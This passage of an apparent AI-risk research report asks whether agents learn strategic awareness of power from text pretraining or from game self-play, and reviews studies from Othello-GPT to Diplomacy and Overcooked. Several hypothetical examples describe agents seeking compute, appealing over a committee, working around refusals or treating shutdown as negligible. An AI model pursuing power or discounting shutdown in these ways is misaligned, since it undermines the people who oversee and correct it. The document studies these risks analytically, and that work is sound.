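The timing of rewards matters as much as the number of actions. If the agent got a signal after each correct step, it would need about 100 tries per step even without a prior, or about 1,000 in total. Self-play also avoids the problem of rare rewards, because almost every game of Go has a winner, even between two beginners. The arithmetic explains well why web agents failed, but it doesn't show that developers should have given up on games. The case for giving up on games depends on Karpathy's other objection, that training in them doesn't lead to an agent that can do an accountant's work.

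Real web tasks can have many more than 100 possible actions per step. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) uses small simulated web pages. Even with all typing tasks removed, the agent chooses among 4 types of action and 1,024 screen positions, which gives 4,096 combinations. It earns a positive reward only for success. A button may cover several positions, so more than one choice can be correct, but a task that takes several clicks is still very hard to solve by accident.

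Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, used human demonstrations to narrow the search on such tasks. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, their system might derive a rough workflow: click an email title, click "Forward", type an address into a text box, click "Send". Each step allows a set of similar actions, such as clicking any email title, and the agent picks one at random. If the set has $n$ members (3 in the example above), each has a probability of $1/n$. The successful attempts then help train a neural network that also takes the page as input.

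Liu and colleagues compared this with training the same network to copy the demonstrations and then improving it by reinforcement learning. Both methods had ten demonstrations per task. On a simulated email inbox, the workflow method succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the other method 43 per cent. On a task that required ticking up to twelve boxes, the figures were 84 and 0 per cent. Neither method could reliably act on every matching post in a social media feed, which took up to twelve steps. Overall, the workflows made learning more than 100 times as sample-efficient as copying. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) also combined imitation of people's keyboard and mouse use with reinforcement learning.

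In these experiments, people had to record demonstrations for the tasks. Manuals, tutorials and forum posts already describe a vast number of tasks, so pretraining could narrow the search on all of them at once. The same should apply to actions that bring power. An agent that types at random will almost never discover that it can get more computing time by politely asking an administrator, but an agent whose model has learned about administrators from text may try this early.

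### "The Second Half"

People criticized learning from scratch before today's agents existed. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* compares it to playing a board game with a friend who tells you which moves are valid but not what they mean or how to score. After weeks and thousands of games, you barely manage to win, though you could have asked about the rules at the start.

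Shunyu Yao, who built some of the earliest agents on language models, extends this into a history of the field in his essay *The Second Half* (2025). He divides reinforcement learning into the algorithm, the environment and the priors. For decades, he says, researchers concentrated on algorithms and started nearly every experiment from scratch. OpenAI then focused on environments, and with Universe and World of Bits it tried to turn the internet or the computer into a game. It made great progress on the video game Dota and on robotic hands, but it never came close to solving web navigation, and agents trained in one domain could not transfer their skills to another. Yao thinks the missing piece was priors, which developers could get from language pretraining, a process unrelated to reinforcement learning. With good priors and a suitable environment, he thinks, the algorithm may be the most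 trivial part.

But in Yao's own early work, pretraining on text was not enough, at least with a model as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2. In 2019 he started from GPT-2 and trained an agent called CALM to play text-based games. It still needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning to improve at a single game, and what it learned didn't transfer to new ones. His slides, *Language Agents*, list both as general weaknesses of agents that learn by trial and error.

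Yao concluded that people do better at a new game because they can think before they act. A player in a dungeon may reason that the place is dangerous and a weapon would help, and that since none is in sight, one might be in a locked chest. If an agent can write out such thoughts as well as choose moves, what it learned from text can affect what it does. Writing out thoughts could also let an agent use strategic knowledge in its plans. For example, an agent that has to save a project could write that the board can overrule the committee, and then draft a letter to the board.

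In ordinary reinforcement learning theory, adding thoughts to an agent's list of actions should make it perform worse. Yao imagines two boxes, one empty and one containing $1 million, so a random choice is worth $500,000 on average. With 98 more empty boxes, the average falls to $10,000, and with infinitely many it falls to nothing. Thoughts are like empty boxes because there are endlessly many of them and none changes the outside world. Yao suggests that thoughts help a pretrained model because it has met these boxes before, in all kinds of situations, and opening them prepares it to choose the right one. He admits that he cannot fully make sense of this. The essay gives better evidence that agents improved once developers combined pretraining, reasoning and reinforcement learning than of how much each contributed.

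### Knowledge from text, planning from rewards

Most people who give text a central role think it supplies the knowledge that later reinforcement learning turns into planning. In the safety literature, Ngo and colleagues made this their working model of how developers would build artificial general intelligence. In the detailed version, a single large network has three outputs: one predicts the next observation, another chooses actions through ordinary language and computer interfaces, and a third estimates how well things are going. Training continues until the system is better than humans at most of its tasks.

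Ngo and colleagues say that language models already have a lot of factual knowledge but don't apply it reliably. They expect reinforcement learning to improve this because applying the knowledge earns reward. An agent that understands what people usually want from AI systems will follow requests better, and an agent that understands its own abilities can choose the course of action most likely to work. Training can therefore improve strategic awareness without rewarding it directly, as long as it helps with rewarded tasks.

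Reinforcement learning can strengthen behaviour that is quite rare at first. Suppose a pretrained agent has to get a company to make a purchase, and in one attempt out of twenty it writes that the finance department must approve the order first, then asks for approval. If these attempts succeed more often than the others, reinforcement learning makes both the thought and the request more likely. After enough training, the agent may check who has authority before most of its actions. But training can strengthen the use of this knowledge only if the knowledge already affects at least a few attempts.

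Planning itself need not come from text. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment with a simple car-racing game in which networks trained only by reinforcement learning learned to predict the outcomes of actions as a by-product. They consider it an open question how much existing networks plan internally, but they expect planning to become more common, because it is often an efficient way to use limited data and because developers will increasingly build networks that can support it.

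Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, combine text with continued discovery. They worked at Google DeepMind, and Edward Hughes had also co-written the 2019 manifesto for autocurricula. They call a system open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to an observer. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the system's product number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ products. The two conditions are

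$$\text{Novel:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable:}\quad \forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that something harder to predict is always still to come. Learnability means that seeing more of the past makes any later product easier to predict. A television showing random noise is not novel, because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about the noise. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones.

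By this standard AlphaGo is open-ended, but only within Go, where it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. AdA was more general, but after about a month of training it produced little that was new, because its worlds and network were too limited. Language models are much broader, but they learn from a fixed dataset, so an observer who had modelled that dataset would eventually find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues propose combining a pretrained model with open-ended search. The model would guide the search towards things that matter to people, and the search would produce knowledge that the training data lacked.

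This also changes the "problem problem" from the 2019 manifesto. Researchers no longer have to invent every task, because a model trained on human writing has some sense of what people find interesting and can propose tasks itself. Hughes and colleagues give the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft. A language model sets it a series of goals, and the agent saves successful skills in a library, without any change to the model's weights. Hughes and colleagues also suggest using the internet as a training environment, which was roughly the idea behind Universe.

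Hughes and colleagues doubt that a fixed collection of text could be enough for superhuman intelligence. People seldom fully record how they arrived at an idea, including what they tried first and why it failed, so a system has to gather some of that experience itself. Strategic awareness may require something similar on a smaller scale. A company's published documents rarely show which manager really makes the decisions or which rule everyone ignores. An agent would have to find this out by asking and experimenting, but what it has learned about companies from text would help it decide whom to ask.

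## The objection that text teaches imitation, not consequences

Some prominent researchers think text leaves out much more than details an agent could find out by asking, such as which manager at one company really makes the decisions. In their view, a model trained on text learns what people say about power, but not what happens when someone uses it. Such a model could discuss boards, budgets and shutdowns fluently without being strategically aware, because Carlsmith's definition of strategic awareness requires an agent to represent what power would cause.

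### Sutton on goals, truth and surprise

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who co-wrote the "Era of Experience" essay, made this objection in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. He said a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can only "predict what a person would say". He doesn't think language models gain a world model by imitating people who have one.

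Sutton's main reason concerns feedback. An agent that expects a door to open when it pushes finds out at once whether it was right. But a language model in a conversation has no goal that would make one reply better than another, so it gets no correction. Sutton concludes that pretraining can't even supply a prior, because a prior is a first guess at the truth, and without a goal there is no truth to guess at. He doesn't count next-token prediction as a goal either, since the model's predictions don't affect which tokens arrive. He adds that the model is never surprised in the sense that matters, because although it can say how a user will probably reply, its weights don't change if the user says something else.

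The lack of a goal is a good objection to calling a model trained only to predict text strategically aware, and Carlsmith would agree, since he requires planning. The objection has less force against an agent that has also had reinforcement learning. Patel gave the example of a model trained to solve olympiad mathematics problems. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal, but said mathematics is a special case because it mostly involves working out the consequences of known rules, whereas in the empirical world an agent has to learn the consequences. Developers now apply the same kind of training well beyond mathematics. According to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, they are currently betting on training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments.

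Sutton's claim about prediction also fits a chat better than pretraining. In a chat, the next token is the model's own contribution, whereas a pretraining document often contains both what someone did and what happened next. If a document describes a project head appealing to the board and then gives the board's answer, training rewards the model for predicting both. Pretraining therefore rewards predicting consequences, as long as somebody wrote them down. The text may still be wrong, as in the flat-earth argument, and the model has no way to check it.

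### Othello boards and taxi routes

Whether predicting text produces a model of what the text describes is partly an empirical question, and researchers have studied it in small worlds where they know the true state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in transcripts of the board game Othello, which were lists of squares. The network never saw a board or a statement of the rules. After it had trained on about 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.

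The researchers then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from Othello-GPT's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. It was wrong on fewer than 2 per cent of squares. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, they altered its internal activity as if a disc had changed colour. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network mainly tracks which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent. A much simpler probe could recover the board when the discs were labelled this way instead of as black or white.

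So prediction can produce an internal model that affects the output, which is evidence against Sutton's general claim. But Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and a model of a small world can look better than it is. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route. The researchers also tested whether the networks had a coherent map. A network with such a map should accept the same onward turns after any two routes that end at the same intersection, and should distinguish routes that end at different ones.

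The networks often failed these tests, and the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their outputs included streets that don't exist. The errors mattered when a journey departed from the usual route. Forcing a detour at about 1 per cent of turns reduced completed journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds. A network trained on random wanderings coped much better than one trained on shortest routes. The result was similar in Othello, where the network trained on random games passed the coherence tests and the one trained on championship games did poorly. Skilled people rarely make pointless moves, so records of their actions contain little evidence of what would happen if they did.

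Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found the same weakness in a network that predicted planetary orbits accurately without having learned the mechanics behind them. When they trained it further to output the force on a planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the law that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

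These were small networks trained on narrow data, so the results don't measure what a large language model knows about companies. But they do show that good prediction is weak evidence of a good model of the world. An agent might know how to get a purchase approved in the usual way but not what to do when the finance department refuses, and gaining or keeping power often involves getting around a refusal.

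### When records of actions mislead

Even a complete and truthful record of what people did, and how it turned out, can give the wrong idea of what an action causes, because people choose their actions for reasons. Suppose that one manager in five has an ally on the board. When the company closes a project, 90 per cent of managers with an ally appeal, and 80 per cent of those appeals succeed. Only 10 per cent of managers without an ally appeal, and 10 per cent of those appeals succeed. If the records don't mention allies, they show this success rate:

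$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{appeal})=\frac{0.2\times0.9\times0.8+0.8\times0.1\times0.1}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1}\approx 0.58$$

If every manager had to appeal, the rate would be

$$P(\text{success}\mid do(\text{appeal}))=0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.1=0.24$$

The notation $do(\text{appeal})$ means somebody makes the appeal happen regardless of the manager's circumstances. A model that learned only from the records would rate an appeal as more than twice as promising as it is for a typical manager. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, but a few documents explaining who was friends with whom would.

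An agent could also find out by experimenting. The question is then whether a system that has only ever imitated others can learn how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, compare this to becoming a scientist by reading a textbook about past experiments. They argue that it is possible in principle if the system can act once training is over. Suppose the training data consist of an expert's actions in many small systems of variables $X_0,\dots,X_n$, each with different causal links. The expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to pursue a goal:

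$$\underbrace{do(X_0=x_0),\ \dots,\ do(X_n=x_n)}_{\text{find out what affects what}}\quad\underbrace{do(X_i=x_i'),\ \dots}_{\text{pursue the goal}}$$

The first part is a fixed routine, so it is easy to imitate. An agent that carries it out in a new system has all the information it needs for the second part, even if the links in that system never appeared in its training data.

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. The agent could intervene five times, enough to try each variable once, and was then told to make one variable as large as possible. It learned only by copying an expert. D never affected E in the training data, even indirectly, but in the tests the agent had to maximise E, and D had the strongest influence on it.

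The agent earned close to the highest possible reward. The researchers also compared its choices with four simpler rules, such as repeating the earlier action that had produced the highest value of E, or relying on correlations. Its choices matched the expert's much better than any of these. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue indicated which five mattered, and the agent learned to test only those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

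They also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. When its prompt included a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases. Explanations helped the smaller agents too, sometimes even when they couldn't tell from the training data alone which of two features mattered. This is encouraging for learning from text, because people who write about what they did often explain why it worked.

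The experiments used very favourable data, though. The expert explored systematically and nearly always acted optimally, whereas managers don't dismiss half their staff at random to learn the effect. The agents also had to be able to act in the test, not just watch. The result refutes the claim that passive training can never teach a system to discover causes. It doesn't show how often training on ordinary text produces this ability, or how well the ability would work where an experiment costs money or makes enemies.

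### LeCun on how little text contains

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, objects that text contains too little information about the world. In June 2026 he said that improving language models might be one way to reach human-level AI, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). His company, AMI Labs, is building systems meant to learn from cameras and other sensors, predict the results of their own actions and use those predictions to plan.

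That February he had supported the point with numbers, telling an audience in India that all public internet text comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly what a child takes in through sight in four years (Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*). The child's share, as set out in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, is

$$16{,}000\ \text{hours}\times 3{,}600\ \tfrac{\text{seconds}}{\text{hour}}\times 2\times10^{6}\ \tfrac{\text{bytes}}{\text{second}}\approx 1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

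By comparison, 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each come to about $0.9\times10^{14}$ bytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence.

The comparison works better for physical skills than for strategic awareness. A four-year-old has seen a hundred trillion bytes, mostly of the same few rooms, and can catch a ball but doesn't know that a court can freeze a bank account. A reader may learn more about who can remove a director from one page of company law, a few thousand bytes, than from a year of watching board meetings without sound. LeCun himself counts law, along with code and mathematics, among the subjects where language supports reasoning and language models are strong.

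LeCun also argues that text prediction works because there are only so many possible tokens, so a model can give each one a probability. The possible next frames of a video are effectively infinite, and he says attempts to predict them pixel by pixel have failed for 20 years. But many of the actions that bring power in an office are text, such as emails, contracts and server commands, and so are most of the responses. In a debate with LeCun, reported in The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, the physicist Adam Brown made the more general point that language models solve olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that their internal circuits suggest they have learned ways of calculating that nobody programmed.

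LeCun's strongest claim is that an agent must predict the consequences of its actions and that language models cannot. As an absolute claim, this is hard to reconcile with agents that repair software. An agent that foresees that changing a function will break another file, and fixes that file first, has predicted a consequence. LeCun could correctly reply that software is orderly and described almost entirely in text, much more so than a construction site or a war.

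### A world too big for text or for games

Sutton also makes a more general argument that he calls the big world hypothesis, which his former student Khurram Javed wrote up as a paper. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton defines it as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent. He thinks this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that even two of the largest systems could not fully model each other, since each is as complex as the other. Every agent therefore has to work with rough approximations, and it does best if it keeps adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

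Sutton says the world is far larger than everything stored on the internet, which counts against text as a complete education. When Patel brought up how much people have to learn in a new job, Sutton replied that this includes what their particular colleagues like, rather than what people like on average. No training set could include all those details in advance.

The objection counts at least as strongly against simulated games. Sutton calls any simulation of the world "microscopic" and says using synthetic data to get beyond human text is "a big mistake". His example is especially relevant to strategic awareness. He was talking to investors and cared what they were thinking, but he said no one could generate synthetic data about other people's minds. A designer of game worlds has the same problem. Human text is at least real evidence about human minds, because people wrote it.

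One of the hosts, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that engineers build the simulator, compare it with real roads and fix its errors, so the process depends on people who already understand driving. He also wants agents to learn from simulators, but from ones the agents build from their own experience and can correct. An agent confined to a company's simulated worlds, as Silver's Ineffable Intelligence plans, would be in the same position as one in the flat-earthers' simulator.

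Not everyone accepts the hypothesis. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts it with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, according to which models trained on different data come to represent the same underlying reality. If that is right, an agent trained on a rich enough range of simulated worlds should work in the real world without further training. Simulation would then be a viable way to train agents, but the same reasoning would support training on text, which is also a partial view of that reality. Neither hypothesis gives game worlds an advantage over text.

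Sutton and Javed's practical complaint is that today's models stop learning when people start using them. Continuing to train a network on each new example tends to overwrite what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes how the human brain avoids this by storing new memories separately at first. Sutton thinks better algorithms can solve the problem. Javed is happy for developers to do as much pretraining as they like, and says the big disagreement is only about what happens afterwards. This objection is much narrower than the claim that pretraining supplies no knowledge.

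Developers may also be able to work around it. An agent can read new information in its context, the text in front of it, without any change to its weights. Patel describes the hope that an employee's first six months of experience might one day fit into a context window. Javed agrees that context changes what a model does, but says the weights must be able to change too. Sutton wants the weights to keep changing because that is how language models formed their concepts in the first place. For many questions about power, though, an agent would need only the facts. If it reads in its notes that the deputy director approves all spending, it can tell whom to ask without forming a new concept.

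### Less accuracy, not an absence of awareness

People also learn most of what they know about power second-hand. Very few have dismissed a chief executive, but many can predict roughly what would happen, because they have read about it or heard from someone who was there. If anything, the big world hypothesis makes Carlsmith's human standard of accuracy easier to meet, because it implies that people's models are very rough approximations too.

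Sutton would not accept such second-hand knowledge as a starting point for human intelligence. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin veneer on top. But a squirrel knows nothing about institutions such as banks, though Sutton may be right about intelligence in general. When Patel described how Arctic hunters learn to catch seals by imitating their elders, because no one could work out all the steps alone, Sutton agreed but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. People learn nearly all they know about institutions from others. Carlsmith's definition doesn't require an agent to have gained its models through its own actions.

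The evidence does support a limit on accuracy. A model trained on text is likely to do worst when the usual route is blocked, when the records leave out why an action worked, or when the outcome depends on one person nobody has written about. There is also a limit on new knowledge, as in the flat-earth argument. Javed says current systems cannot form new abstractions from experience and plan with them, which he thinks a scientific paradigm shift requires.

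Neither limit stops an agent from making plans that involve power. An agent that had learned about appeals only from the misleading records could still decide to appeal to the board, but it would expect to win 58 per cent of the time when the true figure was 24 per cent.

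## What agents trained only in games know about people

An agent trained only in games can't pick up false beliefs from text, but it also has no description of people to start from. It can learn about them only what is useful in its training environment, though that could still be a fair amount. A mathematical result from 2025 implies that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its environment works. Since 2019, researchers have tested game-trained agents with several hundred human players.

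### What the world-model theorem guarantees

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent cannot become good at long and varied tasks without learning how its environment behaves. They assumed that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can eventually get from any state to any other. They also assumed that the agent always has at least two actions to choose from, and that the probability of a given action in a given state leading to a particular next state never changes.

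The agent's goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and some goals offer a choice between sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth $n$ or less, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent. Someone who knows only how the agent acts can then estimate each of these probabilities, $p$, with an error of at most

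$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n-1}}$$

In the proof, an observer learns what the agent knows by offering it choices. Suppose a robot can push a box, and the observer wants to know how often a push sends the box into a corner. The observer lets the robot choose between two goals, getting the box into the corner on at most 30 of the next 100 pushes or on more than 30. A competent robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If the observer repeats this with other numbers in place of 30, the robot's choice will switch near the true frequency. The error shrinks as $n$ grows because a longer series of pushes allows a finer measurement.

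With $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most about 0.07. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the limit on the error is about 0.015, which is more than the probability, so the agent could act as if the event never happened. A shutdown would be a rare event like this in most environments. The theorem also excludes agents that care only about the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that the probabilities can't be inferred from such an agent's choices, even if it is optimal.

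When tested in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's assumptions. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to environments that the agent can only partly observe, and requires competence at a narrower range of goals.

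The theorem covers only the states of the environment in which the agent is competent, so it supports game worlds less strongly than it may seem to. In hide-and-seek, those states are roughly the positions of the players, boxes and ramps, and who has locked what. If the hide-and-seek agents were general enough, they would have to contain an accurate model of how boxes move, but nothing about banks. The theorem applies equally to an agent that can achieve many long-term goals inside a real company. That agent must have learned how the company works, whether from text, games or experience.

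Richens and colleagues add that they proved only that a model exists, not that the agent plans with it, so their theorem doesn't establish Carlsmith's second condition. They also compare it with an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changed environments. Together, the theorems imply that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to cope with a new environment than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. An agent that moves from a game to the real world faces a new environment.

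Other players are part of a game agent's environment, so the agent learns their habits as patterns in what tends to follow each move. An agent that trains with copies of itself can therefore learn an excellent model of those copies, but how well that model fits people depends on how similarly people play.

### Diplomacy from scratch

Diplomacy is a board game about control of Europe. Seven players move units around a map with 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres. A player wins by holding 18 of them. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if its order matches the attack exactly, so allies need to know who will attack where. Researchers often study the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to guess each other's intentions from their moves.

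Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues at Facebook trained an agent, DORA, entirely by self-play (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). They first tried it on a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. It won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 per cent as France, which is considered the much harder side. Its average score was 78 per cent after a statistical correction for luck.

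The researchers then trained DORA on the full seven-player game. A player's score in a drawn game is the square of its number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would each average about 14.3 per cent. The researchers mainly compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier agent that was trained on human games and also looks one turn ahead.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
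|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Agent that started from human games, then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games, then used self-play | DORA | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot had almost no chance among six DORAs, yet a lone DORA did worse than average among six SearchBots. DORA even did badly among agents trained by the same method from different random starting weights. Outsiders did badly because each population had developed its own way of playing.

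Game theory explains why this problem didn't appear in the two-player version. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. In a balanced game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy will at least break even on average against any opponent, including a human. An agent can find such a strategy through self-play, without ever playing against a person.

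With allies, there can be many equilibria, and they don't mix. Suppose two neighbours should attack together, and it doesn't matter whether they attack in the north or the south, as long as they choose the same one. Always attacking in the north is an equilibrium, and so is always attacking in the south. Self-play settles on one by accident, and after that neither copy gains anything by trying the other. If a game has $m$ choices like this, two agents trained separately agree on all of them with probability

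$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

which is about one in a thousand for ten choices. Further self-play makes each agent better at following its own conventions, but gives it no reason to adopt anyone else's.

A follow-up paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), says that self-play can fail in this way even with infinite computing power. In its clearest example, agents trained from scratch that could send each other messages in a cooperative game would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

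### Keeping self-play close to human play

The follow-up introduced Diplodocus, an agent that still learned by self-play but lost value for playing unlike a human. For player $i$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\tilde u_i=u_i-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the player's expected reward, $\pi_i$ is its policy, and $\tau_i$ is a policy that imitates recorded human games. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies differ, and $\lambda$ controls how much that difference matters. The best compromise between reward and imitation gives each move $a$ a probability proportional to $\tau_i(a)\,e^{u_i(a)/\lambda}$.

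Suppose people choose a familiar move 90 per cent of the time and a rarer one 10 per cent, and the rarer move is worth an extra 0.05. The compromise is to choose the rarer move about 15 per cent of the time with $\lambda=0.1$, and about 94 per cent with $\lambda=0.01$. Diplodocus-High, one of two versions, trained in a population that combined these two types of player. In actual games it used a much smaller $\lambda$ for most of its own moves, while expecting the other players to play more like humans.

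Bakhtin and colleagues entered both versions in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. DORA also took part, as did BRBot, an agent trained to respond as well as possible to imitations of human players. Every game had one agent and six anonymous humans. The organisers paid people by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to collude.

| Agent | Average score over 50 games | Rank among 43 regular participants |
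|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The statistical margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans. Three expert players also reviewed the agents' moves without knowing which agent had made them. All three picked one of the two versions of Diplodocus as the strongest, and all three said they would most like to cooperate with one of those versions.

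DORA's score was close to an equal share, so it was roughly average among people, although the same method had produced an agent that beat top players one against one. Starting from human games wasn't enough to fix this, because an agent that then trained by ordinary self-play got worse at predicting human moves as training continued. Diplodocus-High became stronger while still predicting them well.

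In the full game of Diplomacy, players also negotiate in words between turns. Meta's Cicero (2022), which plays this version, added a language model. This fits the argument about English, since self-play on the map would not have taught an agent the language people use to propose alliances.

### Stubborn cooks

Allies in Diplomacy eventually become rivals, which makes it hard to measure cooperation alone. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) had already studied pure cooperation in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and serve it. Both receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

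Carroll and colleagues use two small games to explain why cooperation is harder than competition for an agent that expects perfect play. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 if the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points but gets only 1 if the human makes a mistake. An agent that has trained only with itself can therefore beat imperfect people but be a bad partner for them.

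The researchers recorded people playing about 16 games in each kitchen. They used about half of these games to build one simple imitation of a human player, and the rest to build another. They then trained one agent with the first imitation and compared it with agents that had trained with themselves or with other agents. In simulation, the agents trained without human data did very well when paired with agents trained the same way, but much worse when paired with the second imitation, which no agent had trained with.

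Sixty people then each played five kitchen layouts with one of the agents. The agent trained with imitated humans scored higher than the alternatives in three layouts and about the same as the better one in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the agents' habits, which the imitated humans could not do.

Some of those habits were rigid. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and would wait there for a soup while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected both cooks to go round in a particular direction for a given part of the task. When a person came the other way, the two kept colliding until the person gave way. The agent had never needed to learn that people have no such fixed preference.

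### Cooperation without human data

These failures might suggest that agents need human data to cooperate with people, but later experiments count against that. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got good results in *Overcooked* by varying the agent's partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from different random weights. Save each one at the start, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end.
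2. Train a new agent with all of these saved partners, which no longer learn.

Because the 32 agents trained separately, they developed different conventions, such as which way to turn when they met. Their saved versions also differed in skill. The new agent could not rely on these partners to adapt, so it had to learn to adapt to them.

In a study with 114 people, this agent scored higher than agents trained by self-play, in a shared population or with imitated humans, and the participants preferred it to all of them. So an agent can become a good partner for people without any human data. The result doesn't show that human data is useless, though, because the researchers had only five recorded games per kitchen and trained the imitations on half of that data.

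Agents trained with partners of varying skill did much better than agents trained only with fully trained partners. When paired with a simulated human, the two kinds of agent and their partners delivered an average of 10.6 and 4.7 dishes per game, respectively. With a partner that acted at random, they delivered 8.6 and 1.0. People who are new to a game make odd moves and often stand still, and a half-trained agent is a better model of them than an expert is.

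The agent also used the two pots about as evenly as people did, which could reflect the range of habits among its training partners rather than knowledge of human preferences. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, a method meant to widen that range by searching for conventions that don't work well with one another. In a study with 25 people playing in the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained on these conventions got a higher average score with people than an expert human partner did.

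Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead of the partner. They built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens and trained a single agent in them by self-play. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that an agent trained on arbitrary layouts might have to learn more general ways of coordinating.

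Training in many different kitchens prepares an agent for new people, probably because most arbitrary habits depend on a particular layout. "Always go clockwise" works in a ring-shaped kitchen but means nothing in a room divided by a counter. Getting out of a partner's way is useful almost everywhere, so varied training favours it.

Eighty people played with Jha and colleagues' agent in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than a Fictitious Co-Play agent trained in those kitchens, but lower than E3T, which was also trained in them, through self-play with a partner that sometimes acts at random. People rated Jha and colleagues' agent as the most adaptable and least frustrating, and it had the fewest collisions. Jha and colleagues think its tendency to adapt may have lowered its score, since it also went along with people who were playing badly.

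Agents trained in specific kitchens did much worse in new ones. On 100 newly generated layouts, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play and E3T earned no reward. They had learned something like "go to the third square from the left", which doesn't work when the pot is somewhere else.

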